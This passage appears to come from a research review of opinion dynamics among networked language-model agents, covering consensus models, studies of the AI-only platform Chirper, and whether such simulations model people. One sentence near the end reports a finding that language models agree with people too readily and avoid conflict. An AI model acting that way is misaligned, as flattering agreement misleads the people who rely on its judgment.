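In DeGroot's model, the consensus is an average of the starting opinions, with more weight on influential agents. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, tested this by letting language model agents exchange messages on various networks and using sentiment analysis to turn each message into a number. The agents usually reached consensus, and their disagreement shrank exponentially at close to the rate that DeGroot's model predicts from the network. But the consensus depended on the topic and the language model's biases, and hardly at all on the starting opinions.

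A small change to the averaging rule would produce this pattern. Suppose every agent in each round gives 90% weight to the average of its neighbours' opinions and 10% to a view b that all agents share because they run on the same model. This is the Friedkin–Johnsen rule with the same intrinsic opinion for everyone. The agents converge to b wherever they start, and after 20 rounds their starting opinions have only 12% of the weight.

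*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) tests the Friedkin–Johnsen rule more directly. Under this rule, if each agent's intrinsic opinion is the one it states first, no opinion can leave the range of the opening opinions. This held for some model families, but in others the weight that agents gave to the correct answer moved outside that range, and the intrinsic opinion estimated from the run differed from the opening one. This result qualifies an earlier 2026 conclusion by He and colleagues that opinion formation in language models largely follows the Friedkin–Johnsen rule.

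Bounded confidence has had less support as a model of these agents' default behaviour. According to the same paper, Yun-Shiuan Chuang and colleagues found in 2024 that networked agents tend towards an accurate consensus and split into groups only when their prompts include confirmation bias. Bounded confidence would therefore describe the agents prompted this way better than the unprompted ones.

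### A social network of agents

Chirper is a social media platform whose users are all AI agents. People write a short description for each agent, and the agent then posts, follows others and replies without human control. The platform provides many months of data on agents that choose their own contacts.

In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) analysed seven million posts by 32,000 agents from April 2023 to May 2024. Agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow similar agents as they would have been by chance. The similarity between posts by agents that followed one another also rose about sixfold in a year. The same was true of 4,805 agents that had no initial description.

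This is consistent with social influence but doesn't prove it. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Chirper moved from OpenAI's GPT models to open-source models around July 2023, so some of the growing similarity may come from the change of model. The platform later used Claude 3.7 and then Gemini.

Hashemi and Macy also compared political links on Chirper with those in earlier studies of people. The agents scored higher than people on a measure of polarisation (0.78, compared with 0.33 to 0.42) but much lower on assortativity, which measures how strongly they are linked to others of the same political leaning (0.13, compared with 0.58). Only 43% of follow links ran both ways, so the symmetric ties in *Physics of Agents* don't match this network either.

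### Do these simulations tell us about people?

In *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour*, James He, Felix Wallis and colleagues (2024) found that Chirper agents formed communities around a shared language and, among English-speaking agents, around similar content. People also tend to associate with others like themselves, so the researchers argue that artificial societies could help social scientists simulate groups. The lead author works for a company called Artificial Societies.

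*Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) cites research in which language models given personal backgrounds reproduced the distribution of answers in some human subgroups. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* describes OpinioNet (2026), which uses language-model agents and predicted real opinions on social media better than the Friedkin–Johnsen, Hegselmann–Krause and Deffuant–Weisbuch models.

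Critics point out that the models have opinions and habits of their own. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* cites findings that model opinions differ from those of many US demographic groups, and that agents told to argue for a perspective drift back towards the model's biases. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) notes that language models tend to agree with people too readily and to avoid intense conflict. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) cites a similar bias towards consensus and caution when agents discuss how to allocate funding.

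When simulated populations show the same patterns as human ones, this is weak evidence that the causes are the same. A language model has learned from text in which people argue about politics and describe echo chambers, so it may reproduce these patterns without forming opinions as people do. Predicting how particular people later change their minds, as OpinioNet does, is a harder test than reproducing these patterns. Piao and colleagues say their intervention results suggest hypotheses that still need testing on people, and El and colleagues warn against applying their results to human communities.

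Piao's GPT-3.5 agents drifted to the political left, while communities running on three of El's four models drifted to the right. The two studies used different questions, prompts and models, so a researcher who ran only one of them could easily mistake a feature of the set-up for a tendency of public opinion.
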